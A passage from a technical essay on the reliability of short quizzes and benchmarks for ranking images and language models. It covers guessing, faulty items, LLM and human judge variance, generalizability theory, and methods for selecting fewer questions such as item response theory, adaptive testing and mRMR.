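| 5 features, one question each | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 5 features, two variants each | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 10 features, one question each | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The variants help, but ten different features help twice as much for the same number of questions. Variants make most sense when a short article has no more visible features to ask about. They work only if the guesses are independent. A model biased toward answering that bronze statues wear helmets will give the same wrong answer to both variants. Because QuizRank's answerer can decline to answer, the variants may have less guessing to correct.

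### Guessing, faulty questions and weaker additions

Forced guessing adds noise and narrows the gaps between candidates. If the answerer knows the answer with probability p and otherwise guesses blindly among m options, it answers correctly with probability p + (1 − p)/m. With four options, a true gap of 20 points becomes a gap of 15, because the weaker candidate gains more from lucky guesses. If the answers to different questions are independent, keeping the same reliability requires a quiz longer by a factor of about

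1 + 1/((m − 1)p)

At p = 0.5, guessing multiplies the number of questions needed by 1.7 with four options and by 3 with true-or-false questions. A quiz that needed 22 questions without guessing would need about 37 with four options and 66 with two. The increase is larger for hard quizzes, where p is low and more answers are guesses.

Some questions give the answer away, so the answerer doesn't need the picture. Ji and Adar are not very worried about this, because a hint raises the scores of all the pictures and probably leaves their order unchanged. But such a question doesn't help rank the pictures, so a ten-question quiz with three of them is only as reliable as a seven-question quiz.

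A question with the wrong answer marked as correct is more harmful, because it tends to reward the weaker candidate. Suppose A answers 70% of questions correctly and B answers 60%. On a sound question, A gains an average of 0.1 marks over B. On a true-or-false question with the wrong answer marked as correct, A loses an average of 0.1 marks to B, which cancels the benefit of one sound question. With four options, A loses only about 0.03 marks if wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, because only one of them is marked as correct.

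Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, list four faults: wrong answer keys, bad grading, ambiguous wording and questions that test something other than the intended skill. They warn that one or two poor questions can decide the order of the leading models when a benchmark has become easy for all of them. Adding sound questions reduces this effect, but a process that produces faulty questions at a steady rate will also add more of those.

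One method for finding bad questions is based on the idea that two sound questions should favor the same candidates. For each pair of questions, it measures how well the marks on one predict the marks on the other, assuming that candidates with higher marks on one also get higher marks on the other. It then averages the results for each question, and a human reviewer starts with the questions that fit the rest worst. On three language-model benchmarks and two tests taken by people, the method found known bad questions about as well as the best existing statistics, or better.

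It needs marks from many more than four candidates, though, and a low score is only a reason to check the question. In the David example, the question about the object underfoot is a good one because it covers a part of the statue that the other photographs don't show. It would still get a low score, because only photograph B answers it and B fails both questions about the face.

The formula also assumes that the added questions are as good as the first ones. This is doubtful for QuizRank, whose prompt asks the model to generate as many questions as it can. The model may well start with the most prominent features and finish with minor ones. Suppose a new question has as much error as the existing ones but separates the candidates only b times as well. If all questions count equally, adding m of these to n good ones gives a quiz worth

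(n + mb)² / (n + m)

good questions. Adding one such question to a quiz of ten improves the ranking only if b is above about 0.49. In other words, a new question has to be roughly half as good as the existing ones to be worth including. Five good questions followed by five with b = 0.3 are worth only 4.2 good questions, so the ten-question quiz is worse than its first half.

### Evidence from shortened human tests

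Psychologists have studied the effects of short tests for decades, because long ones tire patients and take up employers' time. Widaman, Little and colleagues (2011) warn that a short form will most likely be a poorer measure than the original. Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma at Tilburg University measured how many wrong decisions short tests cause as well as how much reliability they lose, which makes their research especially relevant to quizzes.

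The loss of reliability follows the formula closely. Sijtsma reports simulated tests made of questions with five-point answers, where each shorter test is a subset of the longer ones. Starting from the five-question test, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the others almost exactly:

| Questions | Alpha in the simulation | Predicted from five questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | — |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
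| 15 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

We can learn little about individual scores from an alpha of 0.70 on five questions. In *Correcting Fallacies in Validity, Reliability, and Classification*, Sijtsma (2009) simulated right-or-wrong tests to find how far apart two people's scores must be to differ significantly. On six questions of modest quality, they had to be about three marks apart, or half the scale. He compares this to a six-centimeter ruler that can only distinguish objects whose lengths differ by at least three centimeters. With 20 questions of the same quality, the required difference was about 5.5 marks, just over a quarter of the scale. QuizRank's quizzes usually have five questions, one fewer than his shorter test.

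Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer (2007), in *On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales*, asked how often a test puts people on the correct side of a cutoff, for example when deciding who needs treatment. They counted a person as consistently classified if at least 90% of hypothetical repetitions of the test would give the right decision. The figures below are for right-or-wrong questions of lower quality, and cover only the people who truly belong above the cutoff:

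| Questions | Consistently classified, cutoff at the top 50% | Consistently classified, cutoff at the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46% | 17% |
| 10 | 58% | 27% |
| 20 | 70% | 42% |
| 40 | 79% | 55% |

When the top half belonged above the cutoff, six highly discriminating questions consistently classified 66% of that half, nearly as many as 20 weaker questions did. But Emons and colleagues point out that such questions are rare and often cover a narrow subject. They recommend at least 20 questions for important decisions, and preferably 40.

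Choosing the best candidates from a group is closer to what QuizRank does. Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma simulated an employer who adds up applicants' scores on five tests and hires those with the highest totals. Sijtsma gives these results for hiring the top 10%:

| Questions in each test | Alpha | Deserving applicants hired | Deserving applicants with at least a 90% chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|---|
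| 5 | 0.70 | 72% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 81% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 87% | 58% |
| 40 | 0.96 | 91% | 70% |

Here a deserving applicant is one whose true score is in the top 10%. Lengthening the tests from 20 to 40 questions raised alpha by only 0.04, but it gave another 12% of the deserving applicants a secure place. The employer would see much less benefit, since the share of deserving applicants hired rose by only four percentage points.

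Short tests are also poor at detecting change in one person, which requires comparing two noisy scores, as ranking two candidates does. In a simulation Sijtsma describes, patients improved by half a standard deviation. A five-question test detected the improvement 39% of the time, and a ten-question test detected it 58% of the time. In *Assessing individual change using short tests and questionnaires*, Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma also found that shorter tests led to more wrong conclusions about individual patients.

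Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma (2013), in *Shortening the S-STAI*, found a similar pattern in real data. They compared twelve published short versions of a 20-question anxiety scale with the original, using answers from 377 patients and 375 of their relatives. Shortening the scale had little effect on reliability but a large effect on the precision of scores. They concluded that the short versions seemed acceptable for research but could cause problems in clinical practice. They scored the short versions using answers to the full scale, so no participant took a shorter test.

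The human studies mostly concern cutoffs and individual scores, so their recommended lengths don't apply directly to rankings of pictures or models. But the distinction between research and individual decisions applies to QuizRank too. Five or six questions per article may be enough to show that genuine pictures beat look-alikes on average across 89 articles, because errors in different articles cancel out. An editor choosing a picture for one article has only that article's questions and can't rely on this averaging.

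## Errors that more questions cannot remove

A longer quiz reduces the luck in the choice of questions, but when a model or a person grades open answers, the ranking also depends on the grader. A grader's preference for one candidate's style will persist however many questions are added. The Spearman–Brown formula does not account for this, because its single error term always shrinks as the quiz grows. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, gives each source of error its own term.

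### Splitting the error by source

Suppose n_j judges each grade every candidate's answers to n_i questions, and do so n_r times. A judge who is strict with everyone lowers all the scores equally, so strictness cancels out of the ranking in the same way as shared difficulty. The errors that affect the order are those that favor one candidate over another. Anand gives the reliability of the average score as

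R = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_si²/n_i + σ_sj²/n_j + σ_sij²/(n_i n_j) + σ_e²/(n_i n_j n_r))

Here σ_s² is the variance of true scores between candidates, the same quantity as σ_c² in the earlier formulas.

| Variance | Source of the error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| σ_si² | Questions that suit particular candidates | More questions |
| σ_sj² | A judge's leanings toward particular candidates | More judges |
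| σ_sij² | A judge's leanings toward a candidate on one question | More questions or judges |
| σ_e² | Different marks for the same answer on repeated runs | More questions, judges or runs |

Extra runs help least, because they reduce only the last term, which extra questions and judges also reduce. But a few runs are needed to measure σ_e² separately from σ_sij². Anand used three, and at first 99.8% of the repeated marks were exact copies. The service that ran the models had stored the first answers and was sending them back, which made every judge look perfectly consistent.

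Estimating all four variances requires every judge to grade every candidate on every question. The researcher can then do a decision study, which predicts the reliability of an untried design by putting its numbers of questions, judges and runs into the formula.

### The ceiling with one judge

With a single judge, adding questions removes every error term except σ_sj². Reliability then levels off at

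σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

If the judge's leanings vary as much as the candidates' true scores, the ceiling is 0.5, however long the quiz is.

For MT-Bench, Anand estimated that one judge drawn from a panel of nine has a reliability of 0.463 with 30 questions and a ceiling of 0.600. Those two figures fix the rest of the curve:

| Questions | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
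| Reliability with one judge | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The first 100 questions bring reliability to 0.55, and the next 900 add only 0.04.

Whether the ceiling applies depends on what the ranking is for. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* explains that reliability depends on which sources of variation the researcher treats as random samples from a larger set. A company that wants to know which answers one particular judge prefers can treat that judge as fixed. The judge's leanings then count as part of the true score, and the ceiling does not apply. Someone who wants to know which model gives better answers has to count those leanings as error.

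### How high the ceiling is

Anand's estimates come from 350,000 judgments. The candidates on the public benchmarks were 14 language models with three prompt setups each, for a total of 42 systems. Judges scored their answers from 0 to 5 on questions from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. For a fourth set, Anand selected questions that separated candidates well.

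Six of the nine judges were current models from two companies. The others were an older model, a deliberately weak one, and a duplicate of one of the six, run through a different provider. Anand treats the six as the main panel, since few people would choose the other three.

| Questions from | Ceiling, six current judges | Ceiling, all nine | Judges needed for 0.8, six current | Judges needed for 0.8, all nine |
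|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand's selected set | 0.929 | 0.746 | 1 | 2 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 | 1 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 | 3 | 7 |
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 | 5 | 25 |

The last two columns assume 30 questions and three runs. With the six current judges, three of the four sets pass 0.8, a conventional threshold for good reliability. MT-Bench falls just short, but the 95% interval for its ceiling runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true value could be above or below the threshold. With all nine judges, none of the sets passes. A reliability figure for a judged benchmark is therefore of little use without a list of the judges.

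The scoring instructions also affect the ceiling. These ceilings come from a generic rubric, but Anand also tried MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a scale of 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the candidates, questions and eight judges common to both tests, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. (The table also contains 0.798, but only by coincidence.)

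With MT-Bench's own instructions, extra judges can replace extra questions at these rates:

| Target reliability | Judges needed with 30 questions | Questions needed with one judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 77 |
| 0.78 | 3 | 209 |
| 0.80 | 3 | No number is enough |

The number of questions needed rises steeply as the target approaches the ceiling, so a small change in the estimated ceiling can change that number greatly. Before Anand matched the two tests, the estimated ceiling was 0.804, and one judge could reach 0.80 with 860 questions. After matching, the estimate fell to 0.798, which puts 0.80 out of reach with any number of questions.

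A panel works only if its members have different leanings. The difference between the duplicate judge and its original was at most 5% of the difference between distinct current models, so adding the duplicate was almost the same as running one judge twice. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from the same family. Six judges from one company may therefore share leanings that averaging cannot remove.

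### Choosing between two answers

Judges agree much more closely when they only have to say which of two answers is better. Anand had four judges compare 12 candidates with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions. The ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.93 to 1.00), so one judge would be enough to pass 0.8. The ceiling was this high partly because the candidates included weak models from 2023, which are easy to tell from newer ones, but it was still at least 0.954 without them.

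With this method, candidates won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers appeared first than when they appeared second. The advantage varied between candidates, reaching 25 points for one. Adding questions with the answers in the same order does not remove this error, so each comparison has to run in both orders, as it did for the 0.986 figure.

One judge may still fail to separate close candidates, even with a ceiling this high. Anand estimates that with one judge and 500 questions, two win rates must differ by 10.1 points to be significantly different. Based on the variances in the same test, unlimited questions would lower this only to about 9 points. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7 points, which is below both thresholds.

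Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that judges can disagree widely even when they see each pair of answers in both orders. Five models re-judged 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models. The nine models being ranked were all strong models from 2025. The rank correlation (τ) with the users' ranking was 0.89 for two judges, 0.67 for another two, and 0.17 for the fifth.

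More comparisons did not fix the weaker judges' errors. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of candidates that the users had clearly separated. The two best judges reliably reproduced the users' order on 22 of them with 25 comparisons each. The other three failed on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, even with the largest samples tested, which had up to 100 comparisons.

A low τ does not prove that a judge is bad, because users vote for what they like and may miss mistakes. The judge with a τ of 0.17 also ran with its reasoning switched off, which could explain its result. Agreement between judges did not guarantee that they were right either, since the two best judges were both wrong about the same pair.

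### Repeating a judge or changing it

Running the same judge again changes a ranking much less than switching to a different judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges grade ten models on Arena-Hard's 500 questions ten times each. The average τ ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 between two runs of the same judge and from 0.42 to 0.87 between different judges. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts on a second run, but most of these changes canceled out over the 500 questions.

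The gap between judges may be somewhat exaggerated, because a length limit cut off some answers and the judges may have penalized this differently. On AlpacaEval 2, the judges agreed much more closely, with a τ of 0.87 to 0.96.

Using several judges need not require more gradings. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) rotated the grading of five models on MT-Bench among five judges. They compared the rankings from a single judge and from rotation with a reference ranking based on all the judges' marks. For the same number of gradings, the top model differed from the reference in 51% of trials with a single judge and 20% with rotation. The average τ rose from 0.66 to 0.96. This test favors rotation because the same five judges also set the reference ranking. Rotation would not remove a bias that all five share.

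On some benchmarks, the choice of judge barely affects the ranking. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several mental skills, five judges produced model rankings with an average correlation of 0.996. The judges agreed most on quantitative questions, whose answers they could check, and least on those that required more subjective judgment.

### Three people and 290 sentences

Human judges can have a much lower ceiling. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), eight language models chose emojis for 290 sentences, and three fluent Bangla speakers each rated how well every choice captured the sentence's emotion.

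The ranking of the models had a reliability of only 0.336, because the three annotators' leanings toward particular models were larger than the differences between the models. With only these annotators, reliability would stay below 0.4 no matter how many sentences were added. Reaching 0.8 with 290 sentences would take 27 annotators, although an estimate based on three people is very rough.

Gemma 3 27B came first when all three annotators' ratings counted. Claude 3 Haiku came first without one annotator and last without another. The usual statistical test, which ignores the choice of annotators, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. A test that treated the three people as a sample of possible annotators found none.

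### When the quiz has an answer key

An answer key replaces the judge, so if the candidates are language models that answer for themselves, σ_sj² disappears and the choice of questions becomes the main problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between questions caused about 80% of the error variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with a key. On a safety benchmark that uses models as judges, differences between judges caused 44%. These shares describe the error in an average score, so they include the effect of judges' strictness, which would not affect a ranking.

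Adding questions also cannot remove error caused by the wording of the instructions, because the wording stays the same for every question. Switching among four versions of the MMLU instructions made little difference. A fifth version left out the request to answer with a letter, and many responses ran too long and were cut off. Messing excluded that version, but including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have made wording responsible for 70% of the error.

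QuizRank has an answer key, but it needs an answerer to answer the questions about each picture. The answerer therefore takes the judge's place in the formula, and σ_sj² measures how much better or worse particular pictures score with one answerer than with another. For example, a model that struggles with dark photographs would lose marks on many questions about a dark photograph. A longer quiz would make that picture's low score more certain without removing the error.

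Statistics computed from one judge's marks cannot reveal these errors. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade 180 short science answers against checklists with known correct verdicts. The judge got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong, yet the reliability statistic KR-20 was 0.522 for its marks and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. Errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. The judge's errors tended to fall on the same answers, so they looked like real differences in quality.

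Without independently correct marks, the only way to detect an answerer's bias is to try another answerer. Ji and Adar did this by rerunning QuizRank with LLaMA-4-Scout, which gave the same rankings as GPT-4o for 26 of 40 articles. In all, the two models' rankings agreed strongly (ρ of at least 0.6) for 32 articles.

The look-alikes made some of this agreement easy. Ignoring ties, if both models always put the look-alike last and ordered the three genuine pictures at random, their rankings would be identical for one article in six and have a ρ of at least 0.6 for half of them. The rankings were actually identical for 65% of articles and had a ρ of at least 0.6 for 80%, so the models very likely agreed about the genuine pictures too.

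Ji and Adar say the rerun covered the full pipeline, so LLaMA may also have written new questions. If it did, the result is better evidence of stability than their test of quiz length, because part-whole overlap could not have produced it. But then we would not know whether the disagreements came from the new questions or the new answerer. Having each model answer both sets of questions would separate these two causes.

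### Stable rankings that measure the wrong thing

Adding both questions and judges can make a ranking very reliable without making it much more accurate. Anand tested this on SummEval, a collection of summaries that three experts had rated. Going from 10 articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The correlation (τ) with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and it leveled off before all nine judges were included. The judges identified between 23% and 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with the 19% expected by chance.

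In the emoji study, for example, models that produced more emojis got higher ratings (ρ = 0.90). When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only responses with the same number of emojis, the new ranking barely correlated with the original (ρ = 0.12). A hundred annotators who all liked long strings of emojis would produce a very stable ranking, but it would mostly measure how many emojis each model produced.

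The main validity check for QuizRank is a comparison with human quiz-takers. LLaMA's and GPT-4o's scores each had a correlation of 0.61 with people's scores. This suggests that the two models are about equally good substitutes for human readers, but it could also mean that they have the same weaknesses.

The correlation of 0.61 is hard to judge because the human averages are so noisy. We can estimate the correlation without this noise by dividing 0.61 by the square root of the averages' reliability. A reliability of 0.5 would give about 0.86, which would be a very good result. A reliability of 0.8 would give about 0.68, which would leave large differences between what helps the model and what helps people. The participants also answered QuizRank's own questions, so their scores cannot show whether those questions cover what makes a good illustration.

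The answerer may recognize the subject and answer from memory. GPT-4o has learned, for example, that the Gayer-Anderson cat, an Egyptian statue, is bronze with gold ornaments. Ji and Adar looked for this problem in eight articles by comparing an old picture with one uploaded after the model's training data ended. The new picture scored one mark higher in three articles and one mark lower in another, and the two tied in the remaining four.

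This is decent evidence that GPT-4o had not memorized particular photographs, but it could still recognize a famous statue in a new photograph. Recognition would help with a clear front view more than with a view of the back, so it could change the order of the pictures as well as raise their scores. The ranking would then partly measure how recognizable each picture is, and more questions would only make that pattern more stable. A direct test would be to crop David's feet out of a photograph and ask what is under them. If the answerer is right much more often than chance, it is probably using its memory.

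## Picking questions so that fewer are needed

The formulas for reliability treat all the questions in a quiz as equally good, so only their number matters. But some questions are much more useful than others for ranking the candidates, and a short quiz made of those can rank them as reliably as a longer quiz of randomly chosen questions. Most methods for finding the useful questions rely on earlier candidates' answers. Language-model benchmarks have many such answers, but a newly written quiz like QuizRank's has none.

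### What makes a question useful

A question helps a ranking if it separates the candidates and does not repeat another question. In the David quiz, the question about the material does not separate the photographs, and the questions about expression and hair length repeat each other.

If we keep only the questions about the hat and the expression, photograph A scores 2, B and C score 1, and D scores 0, which is the same order as in the full quiz. Of the ten possible two-question quizzes, only this one and the one about the hat and hair length keep that order, so a pair of questions chosen at random would do so one time in five.

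We could find these pairs only because we already had all the marks, and they might not suit a fifth photograph. In a black-and-white picture, for example, bronze could look like dark stone, and the question about the material would separate that picture from the others. All the methods below share this weakness, because they select questions that separated the old candidates, and those questions may not separate new ones.

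### Grouping questions by past answers

Anchor Points, which Vivek and colleagues published in 2024, removes repetition by grouping similar questions:

1. Collect the answers of many earlier models, called source models, to every question.
2. Measure how similar each pair of questions is, based on which models did well on them.
3. Sort the questions into as many groups as the short quiz will have questions.
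4. Keep the most central question in each group.
5. Give new models only these questions, and weight each mark by the size of its group.

In the David example, three groups would be the material alone, the hat with the object underfoot (their marks differ for only one photograph), and expression with hair length. Keeping the material, the hat and the expression, with weights of 1, 2 and 2, gives scores of 5, 3, 3 and 1, which is again the correct order. But a group of two has no center, and choosing the object instead of the hat would tie A, B and C. One of the three questions is also about the material, which helps to estimate each photograph's overall score but doesn't help to order the photographs.

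The weights can distort the score when the groups differ greatly in size. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used Anchor Points to choose 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They found that 47% of the groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth held half of all the questions. A lucky answer to the question chosen from a large group therefore counts many times.

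### Item response theory

Item response theory describes each question by its difficulty, b, and its discrimination, a, which is how sharply it separates weaker candidates from stronger ones. In the two-parameter version, a candidate of ability θ answers correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With a high a, the chance rises steeply as ability passes that point.

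The formula also gives the amount that one answer tells us about θ, known as the Fisher information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

| Discrimination, a | How far the difficulty exceeds the ability, b − θ | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 |

Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. One well-matched question with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as four well-matched questions with a discrimination of 1, or about 14 questions with the same discrimination of 2 that are two units too hard.

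Two well-known methods use this model to shorten benchmarks. tinyBenchmarks fits it to the source models' answers, groups the questions by their fitted values instead of their raw marks, and keeps a central question from each group. It can also estimate a new model's ability from the short quiz and use the formula to predict its marks on the remaining questions. metabench divides the range of abilities into one band per quiz question and picks the most informative question for each band. Bowyer and colleagues found that metabench needs many source models to fit its values well, so it did poorly in their tests, which used at most a few dozen.

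### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

A fixed quiz contains some questions that are too hard for the weakest candidates and others that are too easy for the strongest. Adaptive testing avoids this by choosing each question in light of the previous answers. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on medical questions, uses this procedure:

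1. Start with a random question.
2. After each answer, update the estimate of the model's ability.
3. Ask the unused question with the most information at that ability.
4. Stop after a set number of questions.

The quiz rarely selects questions with low discrimination, because a question's information grows with the square of its discrimination (a²). This is an advantage, since Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that many such questions had wrong answer keys.

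Hofmann and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at many stages of their training. To check validity, they used results on one benchmark to predict a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same ability, and measured how many places off the prediction was. They compared adaptive testing with existing methods at the same number of questions:

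| Existing method | Questions per benchmark | Places off, existing method | Places off, adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| Anchor Points | 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| metabench | 143 | 8.7 | 8.6 |

Adaptive testing helped most when there were few questions, and by 143 questions it predicted ranks no better than metabench. Its scores still varied less than a third as much as metabench's from one training stage to the next. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better predictions mainly to scoring models by estimated ability instead of the share of correct answers, and the steadier scores to the adaptive choice of questions.

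Because adaptive testing gives candidates different questions, question difficulty no longer cancels out when they are compared, and the ranking depends on the fitted difficulties being right. If some questions have leaked into the training data of newer models, for example, those models will appear more able than they are. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that adaptively chosen questions may not represent the full benchmark, so scores need suitable corrections to be reliable.

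*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses adaptive testing to rank several models at once, including on tasks with continuous scores. The method stops when it has separated the models at a confidence level the user chooses, so most of the questions go to close competitors. This can save many questions. In the earlier example, four candidates have true scores of 80%, 60%, 55% and 30%, and asking each of them 160 questions, for a total of 640 answers, gives an 84% chance of ordering the middle two correctly. But the first candidate needs only about 27 questions for a 95% chance of finishing above the second, and the last needs about 18 to finish below the third. Stopping early for those two would reduce the total to about 365 answers. In practice nobody knows the gaps in advance, and checking repeatedly for a clear lead makes it more likely that one will appear by chance, so the stopping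 rule has to be strict.

### Avoiding repetition and predicting the full score

Bowyer and colleagues treat the problem as ordinary statistical prediction. They choose a few questions whose marks best predict the score on the full benchmark, then fit a formula to make the prediction.

They choose the questions with a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A question's relevance is the mutual information between its marks and the full scores, across the source models. Its redundancy is its average mutual information with the questions already chosen. The method starts with the most relevant question, then repeatedly adds the question with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy.

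In the David example, the hat, expression and hair length each have a relevance of 0.5 bits, the object underfoot has 0.31, and the material has none. If we start with expression, the method adds the hat next, because the hat shares no information with expression, while hair length shares a full bit, the most that two right-or-wrong questions can share. Expression and the hat are one of the two pairs that reproduce the full order. Four photographs are far too few to estimate mutual information reliably. On right-or-wrong benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues used 15 to 50 source models, and the method performed poorly with 15.

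The prediction step uses ridge regression, which gives each question a weight and penalizes large weights. There are often more questions than source models, so without the penalty many different sets of weights would fit the old scores perfectly. A variant, kernel ridge regression, also takes pairs of questions into account, since getting both right may indicate more than the two marks do separately. Adding the prediction step to Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks improved them too, so part of the benefit comes from better prediction rather than better questions.

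In one set of tests, Bowyer and colleagues used 30 source models to choose a tenth of the questions in each of seven benchmarks. They compared the predicted ranking of other models with the ranking from the full benchmark, first for models similar to the source models and then for stronger ones. For the stronger models, they took the source models from the bottom half of the ranking and the test models from the top 30%.

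| Method | τ, similar models | ρ, similar models | τ, stronger models | ρ, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with kernel ridge regression | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Anchor Points | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Random questions, plain average | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Random questions, corrected average | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

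With 10% of the benchmark's questions, mRMR put about 8% of pairs of similar models in the wrong order, compared with 12% for random questions. By the earlier formula for a short quiz drawn from a long one, random selection would need about 18% of the benchmark to do as well, so careful selection and prediction nearly halved the number of questions needed.

For stronger models, the same method put 24% of pairs in the wrong order, twice as many as random questions did. The results for random questions barely changed, so the stronger models were not inherently much harder to rank. The method probably did worse because mRMR favors questions of medium difficulty for the source models. Much stronger models may get nearly all of these right, and the regression was fitted without any scores that high. The regression's typical error rose from 1.9 to 11.4 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues advise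 against using these question sets for models much better or worse than the source models.

This is a serious limit because people often want to rank new models that are better than all the old ones. Models from an unfamiliar developer are less of a problem. When Bowyer and colleagues excluded one model family from the source models and tested on it, τ fell only from 0.81 to 0.80.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt proposed the corrected average in the last row for ranking stronger models, in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025). The new model answers a random sample of questions, and the method learns to predict the new model's marks from the old models' marks on the same questions. It then adjusts the new model's average if the prediction suggests that the sample was easier or harder than the remaining questions. This method did best on stronger models, but its lead over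 a plain average was too small to be sure of.

Collecting past answers can take a lot of work, and two other methods need fewer of them. Saranathan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SubLIME*, trained a model to predict how closely the ranking from a given subset of questions would match the full ranking. The prediction uses results from only 5 to 20 language models and measures of the questions' difficulty, quality and variety. SubLIME then chooses the subset predicted to match best, which contains 1% to 20% of the questions. Saranathan and colleagues report that it preserved rankings significantly better than other methods on ten benchmarks. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) does not require the old models to have all answered the same questions, although it still needs a collection of their responses.

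### Measuring the smallest gap a short quiz can detect

Rank correlation does not show which pairs of models a short quiz can order. Yauney and colleagues measured this directly, in three steps:

1. Sort pairs of models by the difference between their scores on the full benchmark, in steps of half a percentage point.
2. At each step, find the share of pairs that the short quiz puts in the same order. Ties do not count as agreement.
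3. Report the smallest difference at which this share is at least 80%.

The result is the minimum detectable difference. If it is 5 points, the short quiz agrees with the full benchmark on which of two models ranks higher at least 80% of the time when the models are 5 points apart, but less often when they are closer.

Yauney and colleagues compared Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks and two other selection methods with random sampling. They used published answers from up to 470 models on four benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In each of 50 trials, they ran the selection methods on 300 models' answers and tested the resulting quizzes on 50 other models.

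With ten questions, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, or about 6 points apart on the other two. Most methods did much worse than this. On MMLU, the minimum detectable difference was 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 for random sampling. Selection helped less as the quizzes grew, as these results for MMLU-Pro show:

| Questions | Random sampling | tinyBenchmarks | Anchor Points |
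|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 points | 5.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 4.4 points | 3.7 points | 3.7 points |

At about 250 questions, random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and all of them could detect differences of 2 points or less. On GPQA, which has only 448 questions, the same was true at 200. Anchor Points was the best method for very small quizzes but the worst at 1,000 questions, probably because of its uneven groups. Using more source models to choose the questions helped much less than asking slightly more questions.

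The figures for random sampling are close to the predictions of the formula for ordering a pair. With an error variance of 0.20 per question, the formula gives 17 points for 10 questions, 7.5 for 50 and 5.3 for 100. The actual figures for 50 and 100 are somewhat lower, as expected if models tend to miss the same questions. For MMLU, the formula gives too low a figure for 10 questions, at least partly because it ignores ties.

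Models of the same size are harder to rank because their scores are close. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with about 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method had a minimum detectable difference of at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. Yauney and colleagues conclude that the short quiz is unlikely to preserve the order of these pairs, which is a little too strong because a pair just below the threshold could still keep its order nearly 80% of the time. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could only detect differences of at least 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were no more than 2 points apart.

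The chosen questions were also representative of questions outside the set they came from. Yauney and colleagues split each benchmark in half and chose questions from one half only. When they compared the short quizzes with the unused half, the minimum detectable difference rose by at most half a point. When they chose questions separately for each subject, it rose by about a point for most methods.

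### Why equal values of τ can hide different gaps

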